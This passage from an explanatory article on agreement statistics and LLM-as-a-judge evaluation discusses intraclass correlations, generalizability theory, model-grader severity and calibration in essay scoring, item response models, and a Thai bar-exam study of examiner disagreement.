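| Weighted kappa (squared distance) | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (interval) | 0.71 | −0.05 |
| Pearson correlation | 1 | −0.05 |
| Spearman correlation | 1 | −0.05 |
| Consistency ICC | 1 | −0.05 |
| Absolute ICC | 0.77 | −0.05 |

Judging by the second column, critics seem to have singled out kappa a little unfairly in the long debate over it. Every coefficient that compares disagreement with the spread of the scores gives the same result for these replies, so switching from kappa to an ICC won't help.

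### Which intraclass correlation

Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, set out six forms of the ICC and applied them all to one small dataset in which four graders rated six subjects. The graders had very different standards, with average ratings ranging from 2.5 for the lowest grader to 7.67 for the highest, according to *Intraclass Correlation*, a handbook chapter that reprints the data.

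| | One grader | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|
| One-way | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Absolute agreement | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Consistency | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The one-way form is for studies in which a different set of graders scores each response, as often happens with crowd workers. It counts a grader's severity as error, because these studies can't separate severity from other error. Shrout and Fleiss number the three single-grader forms ICC(1,1), ICC(2,1) and ICC(3,1), in the order of the rows. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, extended the list to ten forms and introduced clearer names, with A for absolute agreement and C for consistency. Readers need to know which form a paper used, because the same ratings can give an ICC of 0.17 under one form and 0.91 under another.

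Some statisticians wanted to drop the consistency form. Bartko argued in 1976 that graders are reliable only if they agree. Shrout and Fleiss thought this too strict, and their reason applies to comparisons of chatbots. Suppose A and B each grade every reply from two chatbots. B's lower scores reduce both chatbots' averages equally, so they don't affect the comparison, and the consistency ICC is appropriate. But if A grades only the first chatbot and B only the second, the first chatbot gains a point just because A graded it. The absolute ICC is appropriate for that design and for any use of a fixed pass mark.

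Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three single-grader forms instead of choosing one in advance. If the three are nearly equal, systematic differences between the graders are negligible. If the consistency form is clearly higher than the absolute form, the graders do differ systematically, and the researcher should report both forms.

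### The reliability of one grader and of a panel

The right-hand column of that table describes the average of four graders, which is more reliable than a single grader's score. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k graders from the reliability r of one:

r_k = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

If one grader has a reliability of 0.30, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.56 for the mean of three graders, 0.75 for seven, and 0.90 for 21. Shrout and Fleiss suggest using the formula to plan a study. They advise starting from the lower end of the confidence interval for single-grader reliability, since a pilot study may overestimate it.

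A panel's reliability describes its average scores, but writers easily misapply it to individual members. Shrout and Fleiss describe a study by Bayes (1972) in which 30 observers rated the interpersonal warmth of 15 people. The average of the 30 ratings had a reliability of 0.90, which Bayes correctly reported. She then interpreted her findings as if they held for individual observers, whose reliability was below 0.30 (about 0.23 by the Spearman–Brown formula). A second panel of 30 would probably have produced similar averages, even though each observer's individual ratings were mostly noise.

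Developers can easily make the same mistake with model graders. They may read that a panel of six models is reliable and then use only one of them, because six cost six times as much.

### Where the cut-offs came from

Papers usually describe an agreement coefficient with an adjective such as "substantial". Landis and Koch (1977) used that word for kappas from 0.61 to 0.80 and "almost perfect" for anything higher. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary and offered them as benchmarks for discussing an example. Koo and Li call an ICC below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent, citing a clinical research textbook. Users of Krippendorff's alpha commonly rely on data at 0.80 or above, draw tentative conclusions down to 0.667 and discard the rest. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (2017) treats values above 0.6 as high agreement for kappa-family statistics.

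So a coefficient of 0.65 could be substantial, high, moderate or a reason to throw the data away, depending on which bands are used. Some of the mismatch arises because the bands belong to different coefficients. But weighted kappa, alpha and the absolute ICC are often close on the same data, and there is no mathematical reason for a boundary at 0.61 or 0.75. Perhaps the only value with a clear meaning is an ICC of 0.5. Below that, as Liljequist and colleagues point out, unwanted variance is larger than the variance of interest.

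Koo and Li say that there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. A low intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) may come from a sample in which the subjects hardly differ, or from too few subjects or raters. They recommend at least 30 varied subjects and three raters. They apply their labels to the confidence interval rather than the estimate. In their example, three raters and 30 subjects give an ICC of 0.932, which looks excellent, but the interval runs from 0.879 to 0.965, so they call it "good to excellent".

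How reliable scores need to be depends on how much error the decision can tolerate. The typical error in a single score is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − reliability). If scores have a standard deviation of one point and a reliability of 0.65, the typical error is 0.59, so a reply with a 4 could easily deserve a 3 or a 5. That is too much error for choosing between two decent replies to the same person. But when comparing two chatbots over 170 replies each, the random part of the error shrinks to about 0.05 in each average, and a reliability of 0.65 may be enough. Even a reliability of 0.90 leaves a typical error of 0.32 in a single score, which would worry someone whose job or exam result depended on it.

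High reliability is no proof that the scores are correct, either, because graders can share the same mistake.

### Three scales and six benchmarks

*Same Judgment, Different Scores* changed the scoring range only for model graders. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, from January 2026, tested the same change on both people and models and compared them using ICCs. Twelve graduate students scored 150 cases on three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100), in separate sessions at least about a week apart. The cases were reshuffled for each session. Six models scored the same cases, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Mistral-7B. All graders could give fractional scores, so the longer scales did not offer finer steps.

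The cases came from six benchmarks, 25 from each. STS-B covers the similarity of sentence pairs, ToxiGen the toxicity of texts, MoralChoice moral decisions, and TruthfulQA the truth of short answers. MT-Bench contains replies to open-ended requests, and SummEval contains summaries of news stories. These last two are the closest to writing that has no answer key.

To compare people with models, the researchers averaged the twelve students' scores for each case, did the same for the six models, and calculated the absolute ICC between the two sets of averages.

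| All 150 cases | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the human panel | 0.957 | 0.941 | 0.953 |
| Reliability of the model panel | 0.944 | 0.950 | 0.947 |
| Agreement between the panels | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

The models agreed with people most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, where they agreed most with each other.

The lead of the 0–5 scale over 0–100 is small. With 150 cases, a rough 95% interval around 0.853 runs from 0.80 to 0.89, although the comparison is somewhat more precise than this interval suggests because the same cases were scored on every scale. The best scale also varied by benchmark. It was 0–10 for MT-Bench (0.570, against 0.517 on 0–5) and 0–100 for STS-B.

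A few people may account for much of the poor result for 0–10. The reliability of the six men's scores was 0.84 on that scale, compared with 0.90 on the other two, while the women's barely changed. The researchers also repeated the comparison for Llama and Gemini at four temperatures. The 0–5 scale came first or within 0.01 of first in all eight runs, but 0–10 came last in only five. Choosing 0–5 therefore looks reasonable, but the evidence against 0–10 is weaker.

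The researchers also had the models alone score a larger set of 5,497 cases, and measured how consistent each model's scores were across the three scales. The average ICC was about 0.95 for toxicity and moral decisions but only 0.74 for MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B's was 0.48. Some of the inconsistency is ordinary variation between runs, since the models ran at temperature 1.

Splitting the 150 cases by benchmark changes the picture much more than changing the scale does. These are the results on 0–5:

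| | Human panel | Model panel | Agreement between the panels | Average gap, in points out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| TruthfulQA (truthfulness) | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| MT-Bench (open requests) | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| SummEval (summaries) | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

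The models were as reliable as the people on similarity and toxicity, but far less reliable on open requests and summaries. The other two scales showed the same pattern.

In the last column, however, the average gap between the human and model scores is smallest on MT-Bench, the benchmark with the lowest agreement coefficient. This could happen if the panels gave most replies similar scores, because a gap of 0.43 points is small on a five-point scale but large compared with small differences between replies. The models here might be adequate for estimating the approximate level of a score, but they are not adequate for determining which replies are better.

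The contrast between people and models also partly reflects panel size, since there were twelve human graders and six model graders. The paper's tables don't specify the form of the ICC, but the text calls these figures panel reliability, which suggests the reliability of the mean. If so, the Spearman–Brown formula can adjust both figures to the same number of graders.

| | Twelve people (reported) | Six people (calculated) | Six models (reported) | One person (calculated) | One model (calculated) |
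|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| SummEval | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| ToxiGen | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

With equal panels, the models' shortfall on MT-Bench drops from 0.27 to 0.19, which is still large. A single student's score for an MT-Bench reply contained more error than signal, and a single model's score was even less reliable. On toxicity, though, a single model was more reliable than a single student. The model figures are for a typical member of a very mixed panel, and a strong model may do considerably better than Mistral-7B.

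The models' pooled figure of 0.944 doesn't reflect any of this. The simple average of their six benchmark results is lower, at 0.82. The paper calls the difference a "reliability illusion" and attributes it to the benchmarks with clear criteria, which dominate the pooled figure.

Pooling can raise an ICC in another way, because it counts differences between benchmarks as differences between responses. Suppose graders score good summaries around 4 and mildly toxic posts around 1. Within each group, real differences have a variance of 0.1 and error has a variance of 0.4, so the ICC of a single grader is 0.2. Pooling the groups adds 2.25 to the variance that counts as real, because of the gap between 4 and 1. The ICC rises to 2.35 / 2.75, or 0.85, although the graders are no better at telling a good summary from a poor one.

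## Where disagreement between graders comes from

An agreement coefficient measures how much graders disagree but doesn't show why. Grader B gave the reply about the sister a 2 for warmth, and grader C gave it a 4. B may be strict with every reply, she may have objected to something in this one, or she may have been tired. If she is strict with every reply, adding a constant to her scores will fix the problem. If she was tired, a second reading will probably help. But if she has a considered objection to this reply, neither remedy will resolve the disagreement, and it isn't obvious that it should be resolved.

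### Four parts of a score

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, separates these causes. Classical test theory puts all measurement error into one term, as *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) explains, while generalizability theory gives each source of error its own. In its simplest form for graders, the model is

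x = μ + q + s + i + e

Here μ is the average score over all responses and graders, and q is how far this response's average score across all graders lies above or below μ. The term s is the grader's severity, negative if the grader is strict, i is the grader's particular reaction to this response, and e is noise that changes from one reading to the next. Suppose the average for warmth is 3.4 and the reply is slightly warmer than average (+0.1). B is strict (−0.5), dislikes the reply's brisk opening (−0.8), and is a little harsher today than usual (−0.2). Her score is 3.4 + 0.1 − 0.5 − 0.8 − 0.2 = 2.

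A researcher can't separate these parts in a single score, but can estimate how much each one varies across the data set if every grader scores every response more than once. Without repeated scores, a grader's particular reaction to a response can't be distinguished from noise in her scoring. Collecting repeats is easy with models, which start afresh on every run, but people may remember the score they gave the first time.

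Write V for the variance of each part. If n graders each score a response k times, the reliability of their mean is

absolute reliability = V_q / [V_q + V_s/n + V_i/n + V_e/(nk)]

relative reliability = V_q / [V_q + V_i/n + V_e/(nk)]

Relative reliability leaves out differences in severity between graders. With one run per grader, the relative coefficient corresponds to the consistency form of the intraclass correlation and the absolute coefficient to the absolute-agreement form. Each coefficient suits the same kinds of study as the corresponding form. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) defines both coefficients for a set of graders that differ in model and in prompt.

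The Spearman–Brown formula covers the special case in which every kind of error is independent from one grader to the next, so averaging n graders divides the total error variance by n. This assumption fails when the same grader scores again, because her random noise changes but her severity and particular reactions stay the same.

In a decision study, or D-study, researchers use estimated variances to predict the reliability of designs they haven't run. With human graders, the limit is usually how many people a study can afford. With models, according to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), more responses, prompts, or runs all require more model calls, so researchers can trade one against another. The paper recommends a small pilot that varies whatever will vary in real use. It also warns against applying the results mechanically,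 because they depend on which prompts and graders the pilot included.

In the model, the thing being measured can also be a whole chatbot instead of a single response. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) points out that adding test questions then doesn't reduce the variance from graders favouring particular chatbots. Suppose real differences between chatbots have a variance of 0.04 and graders' leanings towards particular chatbots have a variance of 0.02. With one grader, reliability can't exceed 0.04 / 0.06, or 0.67, however many questions the test has. With four graders, the limit is 0.89.

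### Twelve models grade the same essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, is the most thorough study so far of these effects in model graders. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 Portuguese essays three times each. Brazilian students had written the essays as practice for ENEM, the national school-leaving exam, which awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English school essays from a 2012 competition. The study used 110,571 model calls and cost about $460.

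The models differed widely in severity. Compared with the human scores, Llama 3.3 was on average 30 points too generous and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points too strict, a gap of 219 points on the same essays. That is about 44 points for each of the five competencies, more than one 40-point step on the official scale. Yet all twelve models correlated about equally well with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation ignores any constant difference, so someone using it to choose a grader would have seen almost no difference between these two models.

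The human scores behind those figures are a weak reference point. The Portuguese essays came from public correction websites, and each has only one human score, with no record of who gave it or how many people took part. So "189 points too strict" means stricter than whatever standard those websites applied. The 219-point spread compares the models with one another, so it doesn't depend on the human scores. Sunkavalli got the same spread and the same order when using the models' average as zero.

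The English essays allow a better comparison with human graders because two trained raters scored each one independently. On average, the two raters differed by 1% of the score range or less. The gap between the strictest and most lenient model was 15% to 33% of the range, depending on the essay set. The gap between the extremes of eleven graders is naturally larger than the gap between two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations. The models' standard deviations were still 8 to 15 times as large as the raters'. Every model was stricter than the trained raters on every set. The best models' scores correlated with one rater's at 0.51 to 0.69, fairly close to the correlations of 0.62 to 0.77 between the two raters.

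A model's severity seems to change with the prompt, so measuring it once may not be enough. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the models' order from lenient to strict stayed nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.89), but rewording the English rubric changed the order considerably (0.56). Asking for one overall score instead of five separate ones moved some models up and others down, by as much as 0.79 of a standard deviation of the human scores. *Knowledge without Wisdom* argues that the choice among three common prompting strategies explained little of the variance in its data, so the effect of wording probably has to be tested for each task.

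### More graders or more runs

Sunkavalli's variance estimates for the Portuguese essays, in squared points, were as follows.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Essay, within a topic | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Grader (severity) | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Grader by topic | 245 | 1.0% |
| Grader by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% |

"Grader by topic" is a model's extra severity or leniency on one essay topic, and "grader by essay" is its particular reaction to one essay. To find how reliably a score separates essays on the same topic, we can leave out the topic's own variance and put the rest into the formula. For one grader run once, absolute reliability is

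13,716 / (13,716 + 4,048 + 245 + 3,471 + 1,877) = 0.59

Using three graders once each divides all four error terms by three, whereas running the same grader three times divides only the last term. The next table extends the calculation to nine calls per essay. The typical error is the square root of the error variance, in points out of 1,000.

| Design | Calls per essay | Absolute reliability | Relative reliability | Typical absolute error |
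|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, one run | 1 | 0.59 | 0.72 | 98 |
| One grader, three runs | 3 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 92 |
| Three graders, one run each | 3 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 57 |
| Three graders, three runs each | 9 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 53 |
| Nine graders, one run each | 9 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 33 |

For the same number of calls, adding new graders raises reliability far more than adding new runs. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.81 for three runs of one model, but the reliability would be only 0.62, and further runs could not raise it above 0.64. The figures in the table also depend on each new grader being an independent draw from the kind of panel Sunkavalli used. Three versions of Claude Sonnet may share many of their reactions, in which case they would raise reliability less than three unrelated models would.

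Sunkavalli reports a much higher coefficient, at least 0.80 with one run for nine of the models and with two runs for the other three, but it counts only repetition as error. With the variances above, it would be 13,716 / (13,716 + 1,877), or 0.88, for one run. The same scores have a reliability of 0.88 as a guide to whether this model would give the same score again, and 0.59 as a guide to whether another model would. Much of the repetition variance came from the temperature of 0.7 that Sunkavalli chose. Setting the temperature to zero removed between 38% and 100% of that variance, depending on the model, but shifted no model's severity by more than 9 points.

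Shared mistakes don't lower any of these figures. If all twelve models overrate long essays, the formula counts that as a real difference between essays. Sunkavalli had predicted that repeated model scores would match a human rater at least as closely as a second trained human does. On three of the four English sets, even the best model matched the human rater less closely than the second human did.

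### Correcting a strict grader

A constant error is the easiest to correct. A developer has people score a small sample of essays, finds the average difference between the human and model scores, and adds it to every model score. When Sunkavalli tested this on essays outside the sample, the root-mean-square error between the models' scores and the human scores fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Also adjusting the spread of the scores lowered the error to 154, but that further improvement was within the margin of error. Matching the two distributions percentile by percentile did worse, at 178, apparently because 100 essays were too few.

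Most of the gap remained, because adding a constant can't change how a model scores one essay relative to another. On some of the English sets, severity also varied with essay quality, so one constant couldn't fit every essay. The human scores also contain errors, which no correction to the model can remove.

With a pass mark of 600 points, Amazon's Nova Lite, one of the strictest models, failed 56% of all essays even though the human score would have passed them. After calibration with 100 essays, the share it wrongly failed fell to 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of the essays were still misclassified.

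A calibration also holds only while the same model is in use. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that severity changed in all five. Going from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, while going from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised them by 125. The smallest change was a drop of 19 points between two versions of Claude Opus. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between terms would have seen its students' scores fall by three quarters of a standard deviation even if their writing had stayed the same. Rescoring the same 20 essays after each update would detect each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point drop would take about 100 essays. The provider also withdrew one model, Sonnet 4, partway through the study.

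Two of Sunkavalli's predictions about severity were wrong. One was that an update would change severity but not agreement with the human scores, but agreement clearly changed in four of the five pairs. The other was that correcting for severity would reorder a ranking of the models by their agreement with people. The correction produced no reversal larger than chance could explain, although the test could have missed small ones. A comparison of halo in models and people was inconclusive.

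These findings come from one preprint about school essays, which ran all the models on one platform. The models had to answer within 100 tokens, so they could not reason before scoring. The calibration tests are weaker evidence than the pre-registered ones because Sunkavalli designed them after seeing the main results. No independent party can confirm when the protocol was frozen. The severity results are still hard to dismiss because they are simple differences between averages over hundreds of essays.

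### Statistical models of the grader

The calculations above treat scores as plain numbers with equal steps. Item response models drop that assumption. They place the quality of a response on a continuous line, much like the threshold model for ordinal ratings, and allow each grader to turn that quality into a score differently. They are especially useful when each grader has scored only some of the responses, because a grader who happened to get the weak ones will look strict in a plain average. Sunkavalli used one such model, many-facet Rasch measurement, but had no missing scores, so simple averages put the graders in the same order as the model did.

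Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the graded response model. The probability that a response of quality θ gets a score of k or higher is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp[−α(θ − β_k)])

The threshold β_k is the quality at which a response has a 50% chance of scoring k or higher, so a strict grader has high thresholds. The discrimination α measures how sharply the grader separates responses on either side of a threshold. With a very low α, good and bad responses get nearly the same mix of scores. With both parameters, we can tell a strict grader from one who hardly responds to quality, which we can't do from a plain average.

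Choi and colleagues applied the model to seven model graders and three kinds of trivial change to the prompt: typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms. They let α and the thresholds vary between versions of the prompt but held the quality of each response fixed. A grader had to pass two checks before they would compare it with people. Responses with the same score had to be about equally close in quality under every version of the prompt, with a coefficient of variation no higher than 0.10. Marginal reliability, the share of variance in the estimated qualities that isn't estimation error, had to reach 0.70.

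No grader passed on every criterion. GPT-4o passed on three of the four criteria for news summaries but failed on coherence, where its scores varied too much when the prompt changed. Larger models were usually more consistent with text. For the fluency of summaries, the coefficient of variation was 0.06 for GPT-4o and 0.60 for GPT-4o-mini. More detailed instructions often made graders less sensitive to wording. Replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one raised marginal reliability, but using seven points brought no consistent further gain.

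*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes a more flexible approach, a Bayesian regression that predicts each score from the grader, the chatbot that wrote the response, the question and any other variable of interest, such as length. A term for the combination of grader and chatbot can show whether a model grader favours its own responses. Another level in the regression can separate the general difference between human and model graders from differences between individual graders. Because the regression is Bayesian, it gives a range of plausible values for each estimate, which is useful when there are only a hundred scores.

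The regression can also explain a low agreement coefficient. In one example by Dubois and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha for a mixed group of people and models was below zero. It was much higher after they removed each grader's estimated severity and simulated the scores again, so most of the disagreement had come from differences in severity. In a simpler example with two graders who always differ by one point, adding that point to the lower grader's scores raises alpha from 0.71 to 1. All the examples in the paper use simulated data, so they show that the method can find biases built into the data but not how common such biases are among real graders.

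### When a reliability describes the responses

Several popular coefficients that seem to measure a grader mostly measure the responses. Zhu (2026) showed this in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, using 210 artificial short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten criteria. Zhu built the answers, so knew which criteria each one met. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded them and returned usable verdicts for 180. About 5% of its individual verdicts were wrong.

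KR-20, a version of Cronbach's alpha for yes/no criteria, measures how consistently the criteria rank the answers. Zhu first warns that it does not measure the grader's reliability. KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones, so a grader that made no mistakes would have had almost the same value. In simulations with Haiku's error rate held constant, Zhu could move KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers differed in quality. Using one grader with one prompt provides no variation between graders, so the grader's errors blend into the other terms.

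The second warning is that a dependability index that takes the pass mark into account, and lies between 0 and 1, can be mistaken for the probability of a correct pass or fail. At a pass mark of six criteria, Haiku made the right decision 90% of the time, but the index was 0.52, and it was only 0.54 for the correct verdicts. The third is that Livingston–Lewis accuracy, which estimates whether a response would still pass or fail under a different sample of criteria, can be higher for a grader that makes mistakes. At a pass mark of five, it was 0.81 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.78 for the correct ones.

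Zhu applies the same reasoning to Choi and colleagues, who interpret a marginal reliability below 0.70 as a fundamental limitation of the model. If the responses hardly differ, any grader will have a low marginal reliability. On their yes/no question of whether chat replies were understandable, all seven models had marginal reliabilities between 0.34 and 0.53, which could easily happen if nearly every reply was understandable. Their test of sensitivity to wording is less open to this objection because it compares prompts on the same responses.

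The reliabilities calculated from Sunkavalli's variances also depend on how much the essays vary. If the variance between essays had been a quarter as large and the graders had made the same errors, absolute reliability for one run would have been 0.26 instead of 0.59. It is therefore worth publishing the variances, or the typical error in points, along with any reliability.

Zhu proposes also calculating each coefficient on the correct verdicts, and reporting how often the grader wrongly accepts or rejects a criterion. Haiku accepted 10.4% of the criteria that an answer didn't meet and rejected only 0.1% of those it did meet, and these error rates are more useful than any of the three coefficients. But this approach requires correct verdicts, and there are none for the warmth of a letter, so a researcher has to vary the graders or the prompts instead.

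### Three examiners and a missing citation

Generalizability theory treats a grader's particular reaction to a response as error. That is reasonable if she misread the response, but she may have understood it and applied a defensible standard that other graders don't share.

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three qualified examiners and 26 LLMs score the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. They all scored out of 10, using the same official rules and model answers. The examiners broadly agreed on 12 of the answers. They disagreed on the other three, which reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the law that the model answer treats as decisive.

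| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Second answer | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Third answer | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

An answer with a correct conclusion gets 0 or 1 point if its reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good", but the rules don't state which word applies when the answer leaves out the decisive section of the law. A thought the omission made the reasoning unusable, while B and C thought the answers had covered the substance of the law without citing the section number. All three models in the table mentioned the missing section in their explanations, so none of them had overlooked it.

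These three answers account for most of the disagreement in the study. Krippendorff's alpha for the examiners was 0.36 over all 15 answers and rises to 0.73 when these three are excluded. For the three models, it rises only from 0.77 to 0.79. Correcting for A's severity wouldn't have helped much. A's average was about 1.65 points below the other two examiners', but adding 1.65 to all of A's scores would leave the first answer at 2.65, still far from the others' 7 and 8, and would raise another answer from 9 to above the maximum.

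On the three disputed answers, 22 of the 26 models averaged 5 or more, which Akarajaradwong and colleagues count as agreeing with B and C. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.9. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to A, averaging 2.33, though it gave one of the three answers a 5.5. Model size, price and manufacturer made no visible difference to the scores.

The models' scores look more like a compromise that happens to lie nearer the majority, so it is a little too strong to say that they adopted the majority view. Only 16 of the 26 models had averages between 6 and 8, the range that B and C used. On the first answer, all three models in the table called the reasoning "acceptable", a category between A's and the one that B and C chose. Three examiners and three disputed answers are too few to tell whether A represents a minority school of examiners or is just one unusually strict person on this point.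 The 95% interval for the examiners' alpha is also wide, from −0.09 to 0.71.

Still, the study shows a danger in the usual practice of choosing the model grader that agrees best with a panel of people. If two of three examiners hold one view, a model that shares the third examiner's view will agree less with the panel and be rejected. The remaining models may then agree closely with one another, and a reader may conclude from this that the question has only one answer.

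A grader that consistently gives unusual scores may still be misapplying the rubric. GPT-5.4 Mini gave the disputed answers 7.5 or 8 each time, although its own explanations consistently described the reasoning as wrong or incomplete. It had in effect graded only the conclusion, while the rubric requires marks for reasoning as well. A grader's explanation can therefore help distinguish a defensible reading of a rubric from a failure to apply it.

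### One correct score or several

A single grader may also find more than one score reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forced-choice ratings, where the grader picks one option, with response-set ratings, where she marks every option she considers reasonable. A response set may include both "yes" and "no" if the instructions allow for both. According to the paper, a forced choice captures less information when the task is underspecified.

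Suppose two groups of 100 graders rate a reply's warmth. In the first group, everyone thinks 3 and 4 are both reasonable and picks one at random. In the second, half are sure the reply deserves a 3 and half are sure it deserves a 4. If each grader must choose one score, both groups give about fifty 3s and fifty 4s, and every agreement coefficient comes out the same. If graders can instead give a response set, which lists every score they find reasonable, the first group agrees completely and the second splits in half. A model that gives the reply a 4 would satisfy everyone in the first group but only half of the second.

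There are still good reasons to require a single score. A bar exam has to pass or fail each candidate, and it would be unfair if the result depended on which examiner read the paper. Akarajaradwong and colleagues cite the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which in 2014 sent 166 papers to two separate committees. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Many disagreements also come from fixable gaps in the rubric. The three Thai examiners didn't discuss any sample answers beforehand, because the researchers wanted to preserve the examiners' natural differences. A ten-minute meeting might have settled their disagreement about missing citations, and letting them record several scores could have become an excuse to skip it.

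The argument against such a rule is that it reflects a choice about what to value, and a single score hides that choice. If the examiners had voted, B and C would have outvoted A, and A's scores would have counted as errors in any later test of a model. Averaging also hides the disagreement, since the mean for the first answer is 5.33, a score that no examiner gave. No authority like the Bar Council can rule on advice to the woman whose sister wants money. A debt counsellor and a family therapist may still disagree after any amount of discussion, and so may the people who read the reply. A rubric that forced them to agree would make the scores more reliable, but only because the scores would measure just one of their standards.

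The better choice seems to depend on whether anyone has the authority to settle the question. An exam board has that authority and should put the rule in the rubric before grading starts. If nobody has it, it is safer to keep the individual scores, or ask graders for response sets, and compare a model grader with each group of people separately. In the Thai study, that comparison would have shown at once that most of the models could acceptably replace B or C on the disputed answers, but none could replace A.

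## Whether the score measures quality

If graders all mistake length for care, they will agree closely and still be wrong. Suppose one chatbot sends the woman four paragraphs about lending money within families, and another sends three kind sentences she could copy into a message to her sister. If every grader gives the long reply a 5 for usefulness and the short one a 3, the agreement coefficients will be high even if she needed the short one. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) draws the usual distinction between random error, which makes scores unreliable, and systematic error, which makes them invalid.

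Graders can agree with each other much more closely than their scores track quality, as an invented example shows. Suppose each grader's usefulness scores have a variance of 1, of which 0.4 comes from real quality, 0.4 from length, and 0.2 from the grader's own errors. Length is unrelated to quality in these replies. Any two graders' scores correlate at 0.8, but each grader's scores correlate with quality at only √0.4, or 0.63. The average score from a panel of ten has a reliability of 0.98 and a correlation with quality of 0.70. Adding more graders can't raise that correlation above 0.71, because averaging removes only the errors that graders don't share.

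### Reliability as an upper limit

Classical test theory treats a score as x = t + e, where t is the response's average score over many repetitions and e is random error. A criterion is some other measure of the same quality, such as the verdict of an expert panel. Random error adds to the variance of the scores but not to their covariance with the criterion y, so

r_xy = r_ty × √ρ

where ρ is the reliability of the scores. Since r_ty can't be more than 1, a score's correlation with any criterion can't be more than the square root of its reliability. This limit is higher than the reliability itself because reliability is the correlation between two sets of scores that both contain error, whereas a criterion might contain none.

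The correction for attenuation, which the psychologist Charles Spearman published in 1904, reverses the calculation. It estimates how strongly the score and the criterion would correlate if neither contained random error:

corrected r = r_xy / √(ρ_x × ρ_y)

Suppose a model's usefulness scores have a reliability of 0.64, an expert panel's have a reliability of 0.81, and the two correlate at 0.54. The model's reliability limits its correlation with any criterion to √0.64, or 0.80. Corrected for unreliability in both sets of scores, the correlation is 0.54 / √(0.64 × 0.81), or 0.75. The corrected correlation helps show whether the model and the experts measure the same thing, but the model's actual scores still correlate with the panel's at 0.54.

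Both formulas assume that the grader's errors are unrelated to the criterion and to the criterion's own errors. A shared bias toward length breaks this assumption. In the invented panel, a researcher who estimates reliability from agreement gets 0.8, which puts the limit at 0.89, far above the true correlation of 0.63. If the criterion is a person with the same bias, the model and the person correlate at 0.8, each has an apparent reliability of 0.8, and the corrected correlation is 0.8 / √(0.8 × 0.8) = 1. This implies perfect measurement, although half of the variance the two graders share comes from length.

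### Stable verdicts that miss a real change

One way to find such errors is to edit a response and see whether the score changes. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, preprint, August 2026) used this method on seven model graders that assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits, such as reordering clauses or changing the format, did not change the strength of the claim. Others overstated it, for example by deleting "may" or by extending a result from one river basin to all of them. Three people labelled 478 edited pairs, and the researchers kept only edits that a majority read as intended.

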